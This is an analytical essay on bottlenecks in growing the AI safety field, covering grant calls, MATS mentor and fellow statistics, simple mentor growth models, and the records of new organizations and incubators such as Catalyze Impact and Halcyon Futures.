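In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research from anyone, including people who had barely thought about the subject. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Applicants could typically ask for between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from research expenses to starting a research organization, although new organizations faced a higher bar and longer checks. The first step took only 300 words. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money.

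The call was close to an ideal test, but its results are hard to find. Open Philanthropy gave no count of applications or awards when it closed the call, and the totals published since don't separate the call from other grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the technical team, reports that the team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, nearly four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the call. Either the call drew many more good proposals than expected, or much of the money went to renewals and to projects grantmakers sought out. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* gives a little support to the second explanation, since in it a member of the team rejects the idea that the job consists of sorting a big pile of proposals.

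On either reading, the team found far more research to fund than in the year before. The supply of good technical projects was therefore larger than Favaloro's first search had suggested, unless the team had started rating projects more generously.

The call is weaker evidence on whether applicants could develop their own agendas, because Open Philanthropy supplied most of the ideas. It listed 21 research areas, with about a hundred example projects, and gave priority to proposals within them. It favoured eight areas, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It set a high bar for three others: language models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far beyond human ability. We would most expect a new agenda to appear in the last of these. Open Philanthropy explained that the list favoured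 areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of importance. Funders have good reason to be careful with ideas their staff can't judge, but a call designed this way mostly measures how many people can carry out research that others have defined.

### The Alignment Project and smaller calls

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published better figures for its Alignment Project, which funds research on building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications.

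As with FTX's Future Fund, that success rate doesn't mean the other applications were bad. UK AISI did not explain why it turned down 41 of the shortlisted proposals. It can't have looked closely at most of the 800 applications, because its timetable allowed one week between the deadline on 10 September 2025 and the first decisions.

The growth of the budget is more informative. The project started with just over £15 million and reached £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. At the average award of about £450,000, the original money would have paid for about 33 projects. UK AISI funded 60, which suggests that the limit had been money rather than a shortage of good proposals. But the later donors may have joined because they heard that the proposals were good, and reviewers may have lowered the bar once there was more to spend.

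UK AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Several members of the team that ran the project left in 2026 to start Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, so the cause may have been a lack of staff rather than a lack of good proposals.

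Two smaller calls produced less information. Schmidt Sciences, which mainly funds academics, made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, by Manifund's count. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports 11 awards worth over $5 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents.

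| Call | Money | Applications | Awards | Who could get or got the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | About $40M planned | No count given | No count given | Anyone, with a higher bar for new organizations |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27M | Over 800 | 60 | Awards described went to Yale and MIT economists, Stanford researchers and the nonprofit LawZero |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | No count given | 27 | Mainly academics |
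| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $5M | No count given | 11 | Recipients include Apollo Research and Caltech |

None of these funders reported what share of its awards created organizations. That share was probably small outside Open Philanthropy's call, since every recipient named in the table already existed. LawZero, which is building an AI system designed to be safe and have little agency, is the newest kind of organization among them, but Yoshua Bengio had founded it before the award. The grants were large enough to start an organization. UK AISI gave up to £1 million, and Hobbhahn's starter package for five people would cost $0.5–1.5 million. But UK AISI judged applicants partly on their team's capability, which presumably favours groups with a record.

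A field can receive many good proposals and still have a shortage of agendas. An award of £450,000 might pay three or four researchers for a year, and a professor can spend it on a single question. An organization of twenty needs an agenda that will supply questions for several years. The calls are therefore evidence that useful research remains to be done, especially in universities, but much weaker evidence that there are enough ideas to build organizations around.

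### Projects waiting for founders

For policy and infrastructure, Coefficient Giving describes the reverse problem: plenty of ideas but nobody to carry them out. The head of its AI governance team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would improve the outcome probably have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. The examples included software that would let an AI company develop and run its models inside protected hardware, technology for verifying international treaties on AI, and a better system for reporting AI incidents. Each could occupy several people for a year or more, so they count as agendas even though they involve little open-ended research.

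Coefficient Giving has since put more of its effort into looking for people. It closed its open call for governance work in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that it was excited about the applications it had funded but was moving staff towards finding and filling gaps itself. That September it launched a call for founders. *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. A companion list, *Build something important*, sets out initiatives that a grantmaker has endorsed and wants to fund.

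The same month, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and warned that the funder would keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If it is turning away good proposals, a shortage of decent ideas can't be limiting its spending.

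However, grantmakers can easily list many projects that ought to exist, and the people best able to build them may have read the list and found it unconvincing. Buhl's point about active grantmaking, that it is hard to pass a vision on to someone else, applies here too. A lack of applications may mean that no founder is available, or that capable founders don't believe in the idea.

There is also little sign of managers who are idle because they have no programme to run. The experienced professionals who struggled to enter the field wanted jobs, and most had not yet looked for a programme to lead. Coefficient Giving thinks many potential founders work at AI companies. Resolution's founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and admitted that they might make it worse by hiring the same people. But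 a researcher may stay at an AI company because she has no idea good enough to leave for. In that case she is a potential leader without an agenda, as the agenda explanation predicts, but she is not counted as idle because she has a job.

Project Tailwind could help separate these explanations. It offers both ideas and money, so if few credible founders come forward, a lack of either is less likely to be the reason. If many do and succeed with projects from the list, they probably lacked an agenda or an invitation. The funder also accepts founders' own ideas, and Coefficient Giving describes a first stage of funding in which a founder can test several before choosing one. A record of which founders arrived with an idea, which took one from the list and which changed direction would be more useful than another survey. The scouts, bounties and workshops that started at the same time will make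 the results harder to interpret.

### Starting without an agenda

Hobbhahn anticipated the agenda argument in 2023 and called it technically true but not quite right. He argued that good agendas usually come from experienced research leaders, who learned under a mentor or through years of academic or independent work. The large AI companies hire most of these people, so few start organizations. He thought others could learn on the job, and said he knew many people without leadership experience who could run an agenda for three to ten staff.

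He also denied that a new group needs a great agenda at the start. For a year or so, he said, it can replicate other people's results, extend their agendas, or take on projects that established organizations usually want to hand over. Its members would build skills and in time develop their own ideas. This is plausible for work where a team can check its results, such as testing models or interpretability, but less convincing for theory, where there may be little to replicate and choosing the question is most of the difficulty. The group also has to decide which results are worth replicating, so it needs some research vision from the start, though less than if it had to invent an agenda.

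As one example, Hobbhahn wrote that he would give over $500,000 for a year to Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that may help explain how neural networks learn. Hoogland became one of the leaders of Timaeus, a group built around that theory. In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI to form Resolution, for which Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Funding this unfinished agenda early would have looked like a good decision three years later. But Hobbhahn chose the example because the idea was already promising, so it supports funding people with half-formed agendas and does not show that groups without an agenda will find one.

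Resolution treats agendas as something people bring with them. Its founders plan to have 40–80 staff within two years and give a handful of research directors substantial freedom over their areas. They have named areas they would like to cover, from learning theory to game theory, but the final selection depends on which directors join. When an agenda comes with the person who will lead it, it is hard to tell a shortage of agendas from a shortage of research leaders.

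Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that promising agendas already exist. He lists AI control, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them), governance, interpretability, and cooperation between AI systems, among others. He also argues that if ideas were the bottleneck, funders should place many bets and expect a few large successes. He proposes prizes and contests for ideas, and incubators for agendas. His examples are Refine, which supported researchers with unconventional approaches to alignment, and a residency run by the research groups PIBBSS and Iliad. He thinks outreach would also bring in ideas, because most smart people work outside the field.

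He gives no results for these programmes, so they show that people have tried to produce agendas but not how well those attempts worked. His point about outsiders has some support. The Alignment Project funded proposals from economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, and Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to do this work. A contest could also provide evidence that the calls can't, because it pays for an idea without requiring the winner to carry it out. A funder could offer the best entries to proven managers and see whether any wanted to run one.

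### What counts as promising

Critics of Kidd accept that his directions can employ many people, but doubt that the work is useful. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem, and that they tend to drift to an easier, ultimately useless one. The commenter accused MATS of doing this by dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd thinks MATS's shift towards experiments is good.

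The long reply to Kidd went further. It expressed doubt that safety would have progressed any less if nobody had done the applied work that scales so easily. As evidence, it claimed that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models, and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. It cited no measurement, and even if the claim about the models is right, the inference is weak. Companies can copy published safety methods, so we would also expect similar models if the research had been useful and had spread. Kidd replied that he did not think Anthropic's safety work had zero value.

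The critics' better argument concerns how the calls work. Newcomers drift towards easier problems partly because funders pay for them. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for new approaches to superintelligence and for conceptual work, and mostly favoured areas where a small team can run experiments on current models. Even Resolution's founders, who want to pursue the harder problem, wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed. They concluded that the field should try many in parallel, which takes more research leaders. A pessimist could instead conclude that the field has no agenda worth scaling up.

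How much this matters can be seen in the example field with money for 100 salaries, 12 leaders who can each direct six people, and agendas that could occupy 90. Suppose Kidd thinks all 90 places are worthwhile, while a critic thinks only 20 of them involve work on the hard problem. Counting only jobs that each considers useful gives

Kidd: min(100, 6 × 12, 90) = 72

critic: min(100, 6 × 12, 20) = 20

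Kidd thinks another leader would add six useful jobs and another agenda would add none. The critic thinks a new agenda on the hard problem with room for ten people would add ten, and another leader would add none. They disagree about which constraint binds even though they agree on every headcount in the field. More applications to the next call for proposals would not settle this, because the critic would ask how many addressed the hard problem.

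Funders' judgements of what is promising are also unreliable. Coefficient Giving says that many of its most important grantees did not look important at first, citing its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS. Reviewers presumably reject some good proposals as weak, which makes good agendas look scarcer than they are. Approving work that is easy to evaluate but not useful has the opposite effect.

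UK AISI has the material for a better test. With consent, it could give 100 of the 800 applications to reviewers from both camps, who would score them without seeing the applicants' names. If the critics found almost nothing worth funding, we would at least know how scarce agendas are by their standard, and we could then ask whether that standard is right. If both camps picked the same dozen proposals that UK AISI had rejected, those teams had good agendas and lacked only a funder.

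## Training-programme records and the supply of mentors

A new team with money, a founder and an agenda still can't use junior staff if it has nobody to teach them. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 described a loop in which organizations with busy senior staff hire only people who need little supervision. On the mentorship view, this loop is what holds the field back, because few newcomers get the experience that would make them senior, and the number of supervisors hardly grows over the next few years.

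The same employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A cautious employer may therefore assume that even a good trainee needs a mentor.

If mentors are the binding constraint, training programmes should have many applicants and few people willing to supervise them. MATS has plenty of both.

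### More mentors than places

According to Kidd in *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS's admission rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3% by summer 2025, or to about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. These figures don't show that admission became easier. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and the 98 fellows that year were 6.7% of that total. The 108 people who accepted offers in 2026 were 4.9% of that year's applications, though "completed" may not mean the same thing in both years.

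These two pages belong to a set of 31 analyses, with an overview in MATS (2026). The set is unsigned, is not on MATS's website and reads like a working paper written partly by machine. Its pages are sometimes inconsistent, for instance giving both 804 and 1,059 as the number of people who reached the stage where mentors review applications.

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. The table combines figures from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, its review of winter 2023–24, and its account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. Kidd gave the figure of 275 in an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*.

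| Round | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | People who offered to mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 7 (all accepted) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | no figure |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 87 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 115 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 275 |

A programme short of mentors would give each of them as many fellows as they could handle, but MATS has reduced the number of fellows per mentor. Kidd told Haimes that MATS rejected about 80% of the 275 mentor applicants, which leaves only 55, so the 100 mentors of 2026 probably include people who share projects within a group. But even 55 mentors would have had about two fellows each, half as many as in 2022. The gap between offers and places is also widening. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, offers to mentor rose 2.4-fold while places rose by 22%. Kidd estimated that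 mentor applications grow 1.5-fold a year and the number of working researchers 1.25-fold.

MATS turns away most of the people who offer to mentor, and its most detailed account of why covers winter 2024–25. The 87 people who offered wanted 223 scholars between them, and MATS planned to admit 80. Twelve advisors rated the offers out of 10. MATS generally accepted anyone rated 7 or higher, and some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to end up with 80 scholars, so with more places it would presumably have accepted more mentors. Yet it filled only 77 places, because some mentors took fewer scholars than it offered them and it had trouble adding others. It could have drawn on the 49 mentors it rejected, which suggests that it also cared a good deal about which mentors it used.

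For summer 2026, MATS accepted roughly the top tenth of mentor applicants outright and ruled out roughly the bottom 40%, or 110 people. If it took 55 in all, it also turned away 110 from the middle. This fits Kidd's remark to Haimes that at least 100 mentors, maybe 150, were good enough but missed the cut, though he may have been counting several rounds. So about half the rejections seem to have been for quality and half for lack of places.

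Money for places is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. At those rates, stipends and computing for the 146 extra scholars whom mentors wanted in winter 2024–25 would have cost about $4 million, or 5% of the field's grants in 2024 by McAleese's count and about 0.2% of what funders expected to give in 2026. The full cost would be higher, but these funders could still pay it. For winter 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. A programme that badly wanted more places would probably have spent the extra money on places instead, unless it needed better terms to attract the people it wanted.

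Staff may be a tighter limit. MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, so MATS needs more managers for each extra batch of fellows. Kidd told Haimes that MATS recently hired only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so it isn't short of operations staff. But he said that the field has no clear way of producing Amplifiers (people who manage and coordinate research) and that few MATS alumni have become Amplifiers.

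MATS rejects some would-be mentors because of how they fit with the rest of the programme. It accepted 11 of 18 in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability, so one subject can have too many mentors while another has too few. The commenter who accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors on the real problems of alignment was referring to two people. According to Kidd, one of them seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee. Fellows don't always get the mentor they want either. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 37% of those who accepted an offer in 2026 joined their first choice, and 17% joined a group that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list.

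The puzzle probably arises mainly because MATS asks little of mentors. A mentor gets a carefully selected researcher for about 12 weeks and gives at least an hour a week, while someone else pays for the stipend, the computing and the research manager. Many researchers who would accept this could not take on a permanent employee. The 275 offers therefore show that plenty of part-time mentoring is available when the trainee is free. They are much weaker evidence of whether a research group could supervise five more staff. The researchers who offer to mentor for MATS may even work for the employers who complain that they lack supervisors.

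An hour a week is also not much time. In a MATS survey of alumni, the mentors who gave less value were generally those with very little time, which supports the claim that supervision is limited. In an earlier MATS survey, 61% of scholars said at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. But in the alumni survey, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, while 72% rated mentorship that way. Fellows apparently teach one another a lot, so a programme can support more fellows per mentor than the loop suggests.

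Other programmes use some of the surplus. Kidd passes on the names of good mentors MATS can't take. He also told Haimes that many MATS fellows have mentored for AI Safety Camp, during MATS or straight after it, and for SPAR, a remote programme that asks for less commitment. Astra, Pivotal and LASR Labs also bring newcomers together with researchers for a few months. ARENA teaches a set course in machine learning engineering, so it needs teachers more than research mentors.

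Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, but wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth. Both can be true if a founder's job is to turn willing mentors into training places by finding the money, the office and the research managers. MATS's records fit this explanation better than they fit a simple shortage of willing mentors.

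### Did participants get better or worse?

Kidd and his critic disagreed over whether MATS participants had improved. Kidd cited mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test, which he said had "consistently increased". The ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* don't quite support his claim.

| Round | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or more |
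|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The last increase is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, given the spread of the ratings. But Kidd wrote before that round, when the ratings were flat. He may have been thinking of earlier ratings, which the analysis leaves out. The ratings don't show a decline either, although different mentors rate each round and may use different standards.

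The coding test is weaker evidence. In three rounds, MATS found that test scores predicted who got in but did not correlate with mentors' later ratings. We would partly expect the lack of correlation, because most people who get in score well, so their scores differ little. Still, if the scores don't predict good work in the programme, rising scores are a poor sign that fellows have improved.

The critic cared more about strategy, which the rating partly covers because it averages knowledge of AI safety, commitment to the mission, domain skill and research execution. But mentors who rate a fellow highly on one item tend to do so on all four. MATS found that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation and called it a halo effect. A fellow who runs excellent experiments but has barely thought about the risks could therefore get a high average. The critic had guessed that ratings rose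 because more mentors were looking only for machine learning skill, and these figures don't rule that out.

His own evidence consists of conversations with participants. One person who attended both the 2023 and 2025 summer rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The 2023 round had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very weak. In 2025 they met people who seemed never to have thought seriously about existential risk, though they believed most participants were very concerned about it.

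Kidd and the critic could both be right about the numbers. Kidd accepts that the share of strong Connectors, who originate ideas, seems to have fallen, but argues that their number has generally grown. Suppose 9 of 31 fellows had their own strategic view in 2022 and 12 of 120 have one now. The share would have dropped from 29% to 10% while the number rose by a third. Kidd would be pleased with the 12 and expect most of the other 108 to become useful experimenters, while the critic would worry that the 108 make the 12 harder to find. MATS presumably still has the written applications from each year, so it could check the trend by removing names and dates, mixing the applications, and asking judges chosen by both sides to score the reasoning about AI risk.

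### How fast mentors can multiply

Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each of whom trains two people a year, and one trainee in ten becomes a mentor three years later. Nobody retires. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

M(t) = M(t − 1) + 0.2 × M(t − 3)

The number of mentors stays at 120 for two years. In year three, 20 of the first 200 trainees become mentors, and the total then rises to 140, 160, 184, 212 and, in year eight, 244. Growth settles at about 15% a year, so the number of mentors doubles roughly every five years. McAleese's counts imply that technical staff grow by 26% a year. If both rates continued, the number of staff per mentor would double in under eight years.

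| Trainees per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Years until they do | Long-run growth in mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 in 10 | 3 | 34% |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 | 40% |

Growing tenfold in eight years, the bottom of Kidd's range, requires growth of 33% a year. With two trainees per mentor and a three-year wait, about three in ten trainees would have to become mentors. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leads and field-builders fastest, rather than those it can improve most. That approach looks sensible here because it raises the share of trainees who become mentors and shortens the wait.

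The most important input to the model is the share of alumni who become mentors. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, though many of them would probably have entered the field anyway. Kidd adds that some of the best alumni now mentor for MATS or run teams at AI companies. If one in ten of all 527 alumni became mentors, there would be about 53 of them.

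The model also assumes that every new mentor is a former trainee. Offers to mentor at MATS grew far faster than 15% a year, presumably because more established researchers heard of the programme or moved into the field. Such growth can continue for some years, but the supply of researchers trained elsewhere is limited.

Hobbhahn agreed in 2023 that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but thought new organizations would relieve it. He argued that many potential mentors hold comfortable jobs at large AI companies and have little reason to take on newcomers. He also thought plenty of fairly junior people would already make decent mentors, because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts, and that new organizations would give them somewhere to learn. In the model, this means more trainees can become mentors, and sooner. If one in five become mentors after one year, instead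 of one in ten after three years, growth rises from 15% to 40%.

A little evidence supports this. MATS's mentors in winter 2023–24 reported that they had become 18% better at mentoring, on average, and fellows who mentor for SPAR do so within months of being trainees themselves. But the 18% is the mentors' own estimate, and the model counts a mentor with one year's experience the same as one with ten. If inexperienced mentors teach less well, fewer of their trainees will become good mentors, and the 40% will not last. A new organization also adds less if its founder stops supervising people at a previous employer.

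### Mentors and managers

Mentoring and managing both involve supervising people, so the two shortages may be the same one. But a mentor also needs research judgement, and a manager usually has to hire, assess and sometimes dismiss people, most of which a fellowship mentor avoids. Kidd told Haimes that giving negative performance reviews and letting people go are the parts of his job he likes least.

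MATS has tried giving some of the work to research managers, who track progress, help fellows who are stuck and coordinate projects, while mentors guide the research. In winter 2023–24, mentors told MATS that this support let them accomplish 10% more, saved them four hours and was worth $3,000 (all medians). A mentor who spends an hour a week with each of three scholars for ten weeks has 30 hours of meetings, so a four-hour saving is useful but small. In the model, if each mentor could train 10% more people, growth in mentors would rise only from 15% to about 16%.

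So in a fellowship, outside project managers can't do much about a shortage of mentors, because mentors mostly provide research judgement. But the estimate comes from at most 20 mentors and leaves out whatever the research managers did for fellows directly. Managers' and mentors' work overlaps more inside an organization, where a team lead supervises the same people for years and deals with pay, hiring and disputes as well as research. Someone else can take over much of that work, and MATS's guess that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators refers to this situation. Hiring a manager may help a lot when a mid-sized organization says it lacks mentors.

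### AI agents and a senior researcher's time

The number of newcomers one person can supervise could change if AI agents do much of the work. Some teams at AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. Whether this lets a senior researcher direct more people depends on which parts of the work the agents take over.

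Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for other people's projects. Each newcomer's project takes one of those hours to decide what to do next and two to check the results, so she can direct four newcomers. If AI agents let each newcomer do twice as much, there are twice as many decisions to make and results to check. Each newcomer then needs six hours, so she can direct only two, and her group produces as much as before with half as many newcomers. If agents could also reliably do half of the checking, each newcomer would need four hours, so she could direct three and the group would produce 50% more.

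In the interviews, experienced people still had to do the checking, because juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. A newcomer may therefore take up more of a supervisor's time with an agent than without one. Agents have improved a great deal since late 2025, so this may already be changing for code, where tests can catch many errors, but there is no equivalent test for choosing a research direction.

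MATS has used AI to save mentors time in admissions. In the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 rounds, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants, and MATS added some central review the following winter. In summer 2026, language models screened the applications and scored them against set criteria, and only 804 of the 2,203 went on to mentors. The scores help but don't replace a mentor's judgement. MATS reports that, among applicants who reached mentors, one whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than one whom no mentor ranked about 68% of the time. The screening doesn't reduce the hour a week that mentors spend with each fellow once the programme starts.

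Agents could also make the long-term shortage worse. A senior researcher who directs agents instead of newcomers may produce more research this year but train nobody. If mentors in the model train one person a year instead of two, growth in the number of mentors falls from 15% to under 9%. Employers who stop hiring juniors but want more Connectors will have to find them among researchers trained elsewhere.

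## The record of new organizations and incubators

Surveys and grant totals are only indirect evidence of what is scarce. The history of a particular organization lets us look at what was holding it back at each stage. But these histories predictably understate any shortage of founders, because every organization that exists found one. An organization's early troubles will mostly concern money, staff or ideas, however rare founders are. Incubator records partly correct for this, because some of the people incubators take in haven't founded anything yet.

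### Four organizations

The programme that became MATS was a side project of some Stanford students when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent staff. Kidd, one of the five, told Haimes that he visited Berkeley during the programme and gave the organizers recommendations, and that they asked him to help run the next round. The organizers then left, one of them to co-found the Center for AI Safety. Kidd and Christian Smith, who joined soon afterwards, have run MATS since.

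So MATS lacked someone to run it in 2022. Money was easy to get that summer, and MATS never took any from FTX. It lost an organizer to another new organization, as we would expect if few people can start organizations. But his successor was a physicist who had led a student group and had never managed people professionally, and the field's leaders would hardly have named him as a potential founder in a survey.

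MATS's later growth depended on the trust of its funder, Open Philanthropy. Kidd studied how Open Philanthropy decided what to fund, then formed a committee of the experts it consulted, and that committee still chooses MATS's mentors. Haimes worried that MATS was picking mentors to please its funder. Kidd denied this, though he said the funder's staff had discussed the choice of research with MATS a good deal in the early days. As the staff came to trust the committee, they left the choices to it and gave MATS more money. In summer 2026, MATS took 120 fellows in one round. Kidd had moved to Berkeley to meet the grantmakers, and a founder who couldn't do that would probably have found this much harder.

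Apollo Research started in 2023, and its founder, Hobbhahn, soon had operations staff and more good applicants than he could hire. By his estimate of what a researcher costs, the $882,000 that SFF gave Apollo in its first year would have paid for three to nine people. Money therefore limited Apollo's size, and the number of people who could supervise newcomers probably did too. Hobbhahn nevertheless thought the field lacked founders. He wrote that many people were "lurking", meaning they wouldn't start an organization themselves but would quickly join one if somebody else committed to it. Apollo didn't face this shortage because it already had a founder. Three years later, it was on Scott Alexander's list of groups that could each use another $10 million.

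Redwood Research grew quickly, but by 2023 it had decided to scale down. It was not short of applicants, since Hobbhahn knew of good people who had failed to get into its training programmes. Plausibly, its early research could not usefully occupy a large team, though poor management or a funder's change of mind would look much the same from outside. Hobbhahn called Redwood a mostly successful experiment because it had trained very good researchers, but he also suspected that its downsizing had made funders more cautious, which, if true, left less money for other organizations.

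Redwood's work on AI control has spread to the UK's AI Security Institute since 2023, when the organization would have looked disappointing by headcount. Coefficient Giving considers this work among the most promising ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Two of the eleven organizations in one incubator's first cohort set out to turn AI control into practical tools. A small team with a good agenda has thus created work for people at several other organizations.

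The fourth history should be of an organization whose founder was recruited by a funder, but funders seldom name such people. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and that readers would have to trust him. One of the few examples he gave was Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should. A grantmaker had encouraged its founders to be more ambitious. It began as a research nonprofit with support from Coefficient Giving and is now a startup backed by Y Combinator.

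Theorem is weak evidence that a funder can find founders by searching, because the grantmaker enlarged the plans of people who had already started. Funders could provide better evidence, without naming anyone, by publishing how many people they approached, how many of those started something, and how many of the resulting organizations still exist.

### What the incubators report

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, has published the most about its results. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* (2023) set out a plan and a budget for up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs to spend three months, two of them in London, learning to run an organization, looking for co-founders and meeting donors. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze Impact reported over 200 applicants and 11 organizations, whose work ranged from hardware security to AI control.

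Unusually, Catalyze had set targets in advance. It wanted at least 30% of the organizations, or four in a group of 11, to raise over $1 million each within a year. A few months after the programme, Catalyze Impact described three promising ones, which had raised nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from its network of donors. According to a March 2026 copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, most of a total of about 15 organizations had raised "6 or 7 figures". That could mean anything from $100,000 to just under $10 million, so we can't tell whether Catalyze met the target.

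Another target was for three in five participants to find a co-founder and still be working with them four months later. When Catalyze Impact introduced the 11 organizations, at least seven listed only one founder. Two of these founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, both wanted to automate safety research, and they later appeared as the co-founders of a new organization, Coordinal Research. This looks like successful matchmaking, but it apparently also reduced the number of organizations from 11 to 10.

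Halcyon Futures, which is both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm, approaches accomplished people from other fields. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it helped launch over 20 organizations and companies in two years, and that these went on to raise over $300 million. The average is up to $15 million each, but a few large investments could account for most of the total. Halcyon's staff also supervise MATS fellows who want to build organizations, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

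Seldon Lab invests in the startups it supports. Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety* explains that the lab chose its first group by invitation. The group included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, which Seldon says raised over $10 million and made sales to Anthropic and xAI. BlueDot Impact's programme lasts only five days, during which pairs of potential co-founders work on a problem together in San Francisco. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* promises up to $200,000 within two weeks to those whose pitch succeeds.

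| Programme | Who took part | Organizations | Money they raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, pilot | Chosen from over 200 applicants | 11 | $15,000 to $190,000 each for three of them |
| Catalyze Impact, to March 2026 | – | About 15 | Six or seven figures for most |
| Halcyon Futures, first two years | – | Over 20 | Over $300M |
| Seldon Lab, first group | By invitation | – | Over $10M |
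| Seldon Lab, second group (2026) | Six teams | 6 | – |
| BlueDot Impact, Incubator Week | 50 people | – | Over $10M from outside funders |

All these figures come from the programmes themselves, and none includes the number of organizations that still operate. There is some evidence that individual organizations have survived. For example, Luthien, which came out of Catalyze's pilot, pitched at the event for Seldon's second group in April 2026, more than a year after the pilot ended.

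Three other programmes also incubate organizations. Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, used to run an incubator for "pre-idea entrepreneurs" as well as early teams. It now offers a six-month residency for three to six founding teams and takes no equity. Applications for the January 2027 group have closed. Entrepreneur First's def/acc backs "defensive" technology. The *Founder Toolkit* describes its theory as the idea that *more* technology is often the best answer to technological risk. Kidd also recommends 5050, which the investment firm Fifty Years runs. TamperSec, which makes a box that detects tampering with AI hardware, went through both def/acc and Catalyze.

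The incubators disagree about what founders lack. Catalyze planned to select researchers who already had a promising direction and find them co-founders. BlueDot asks people to bring a co-founder and promises to help them find an idea. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers money and a list of projects.

### Which ran out first

Catalyze's pilot was short of funding but not of would-be founders. Catalyze wanted $635,000 and said it could run a reduced version for $260,000. It had hoped to be running the programme by the spring of 2024, but by then it had raised about $130,000, while about 130 people had expressed interest. The pilot began about eight months late, with the first part online.

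The lack of money also affected who could take part. Catalyze Impact originally budgeted a stipend of about $2,400 a month, which it called quite low. It feared that a cheaper programme would put off senior people with mortgages and families. A donor who looked at the participants might have concluded that experienced founders were scarce.

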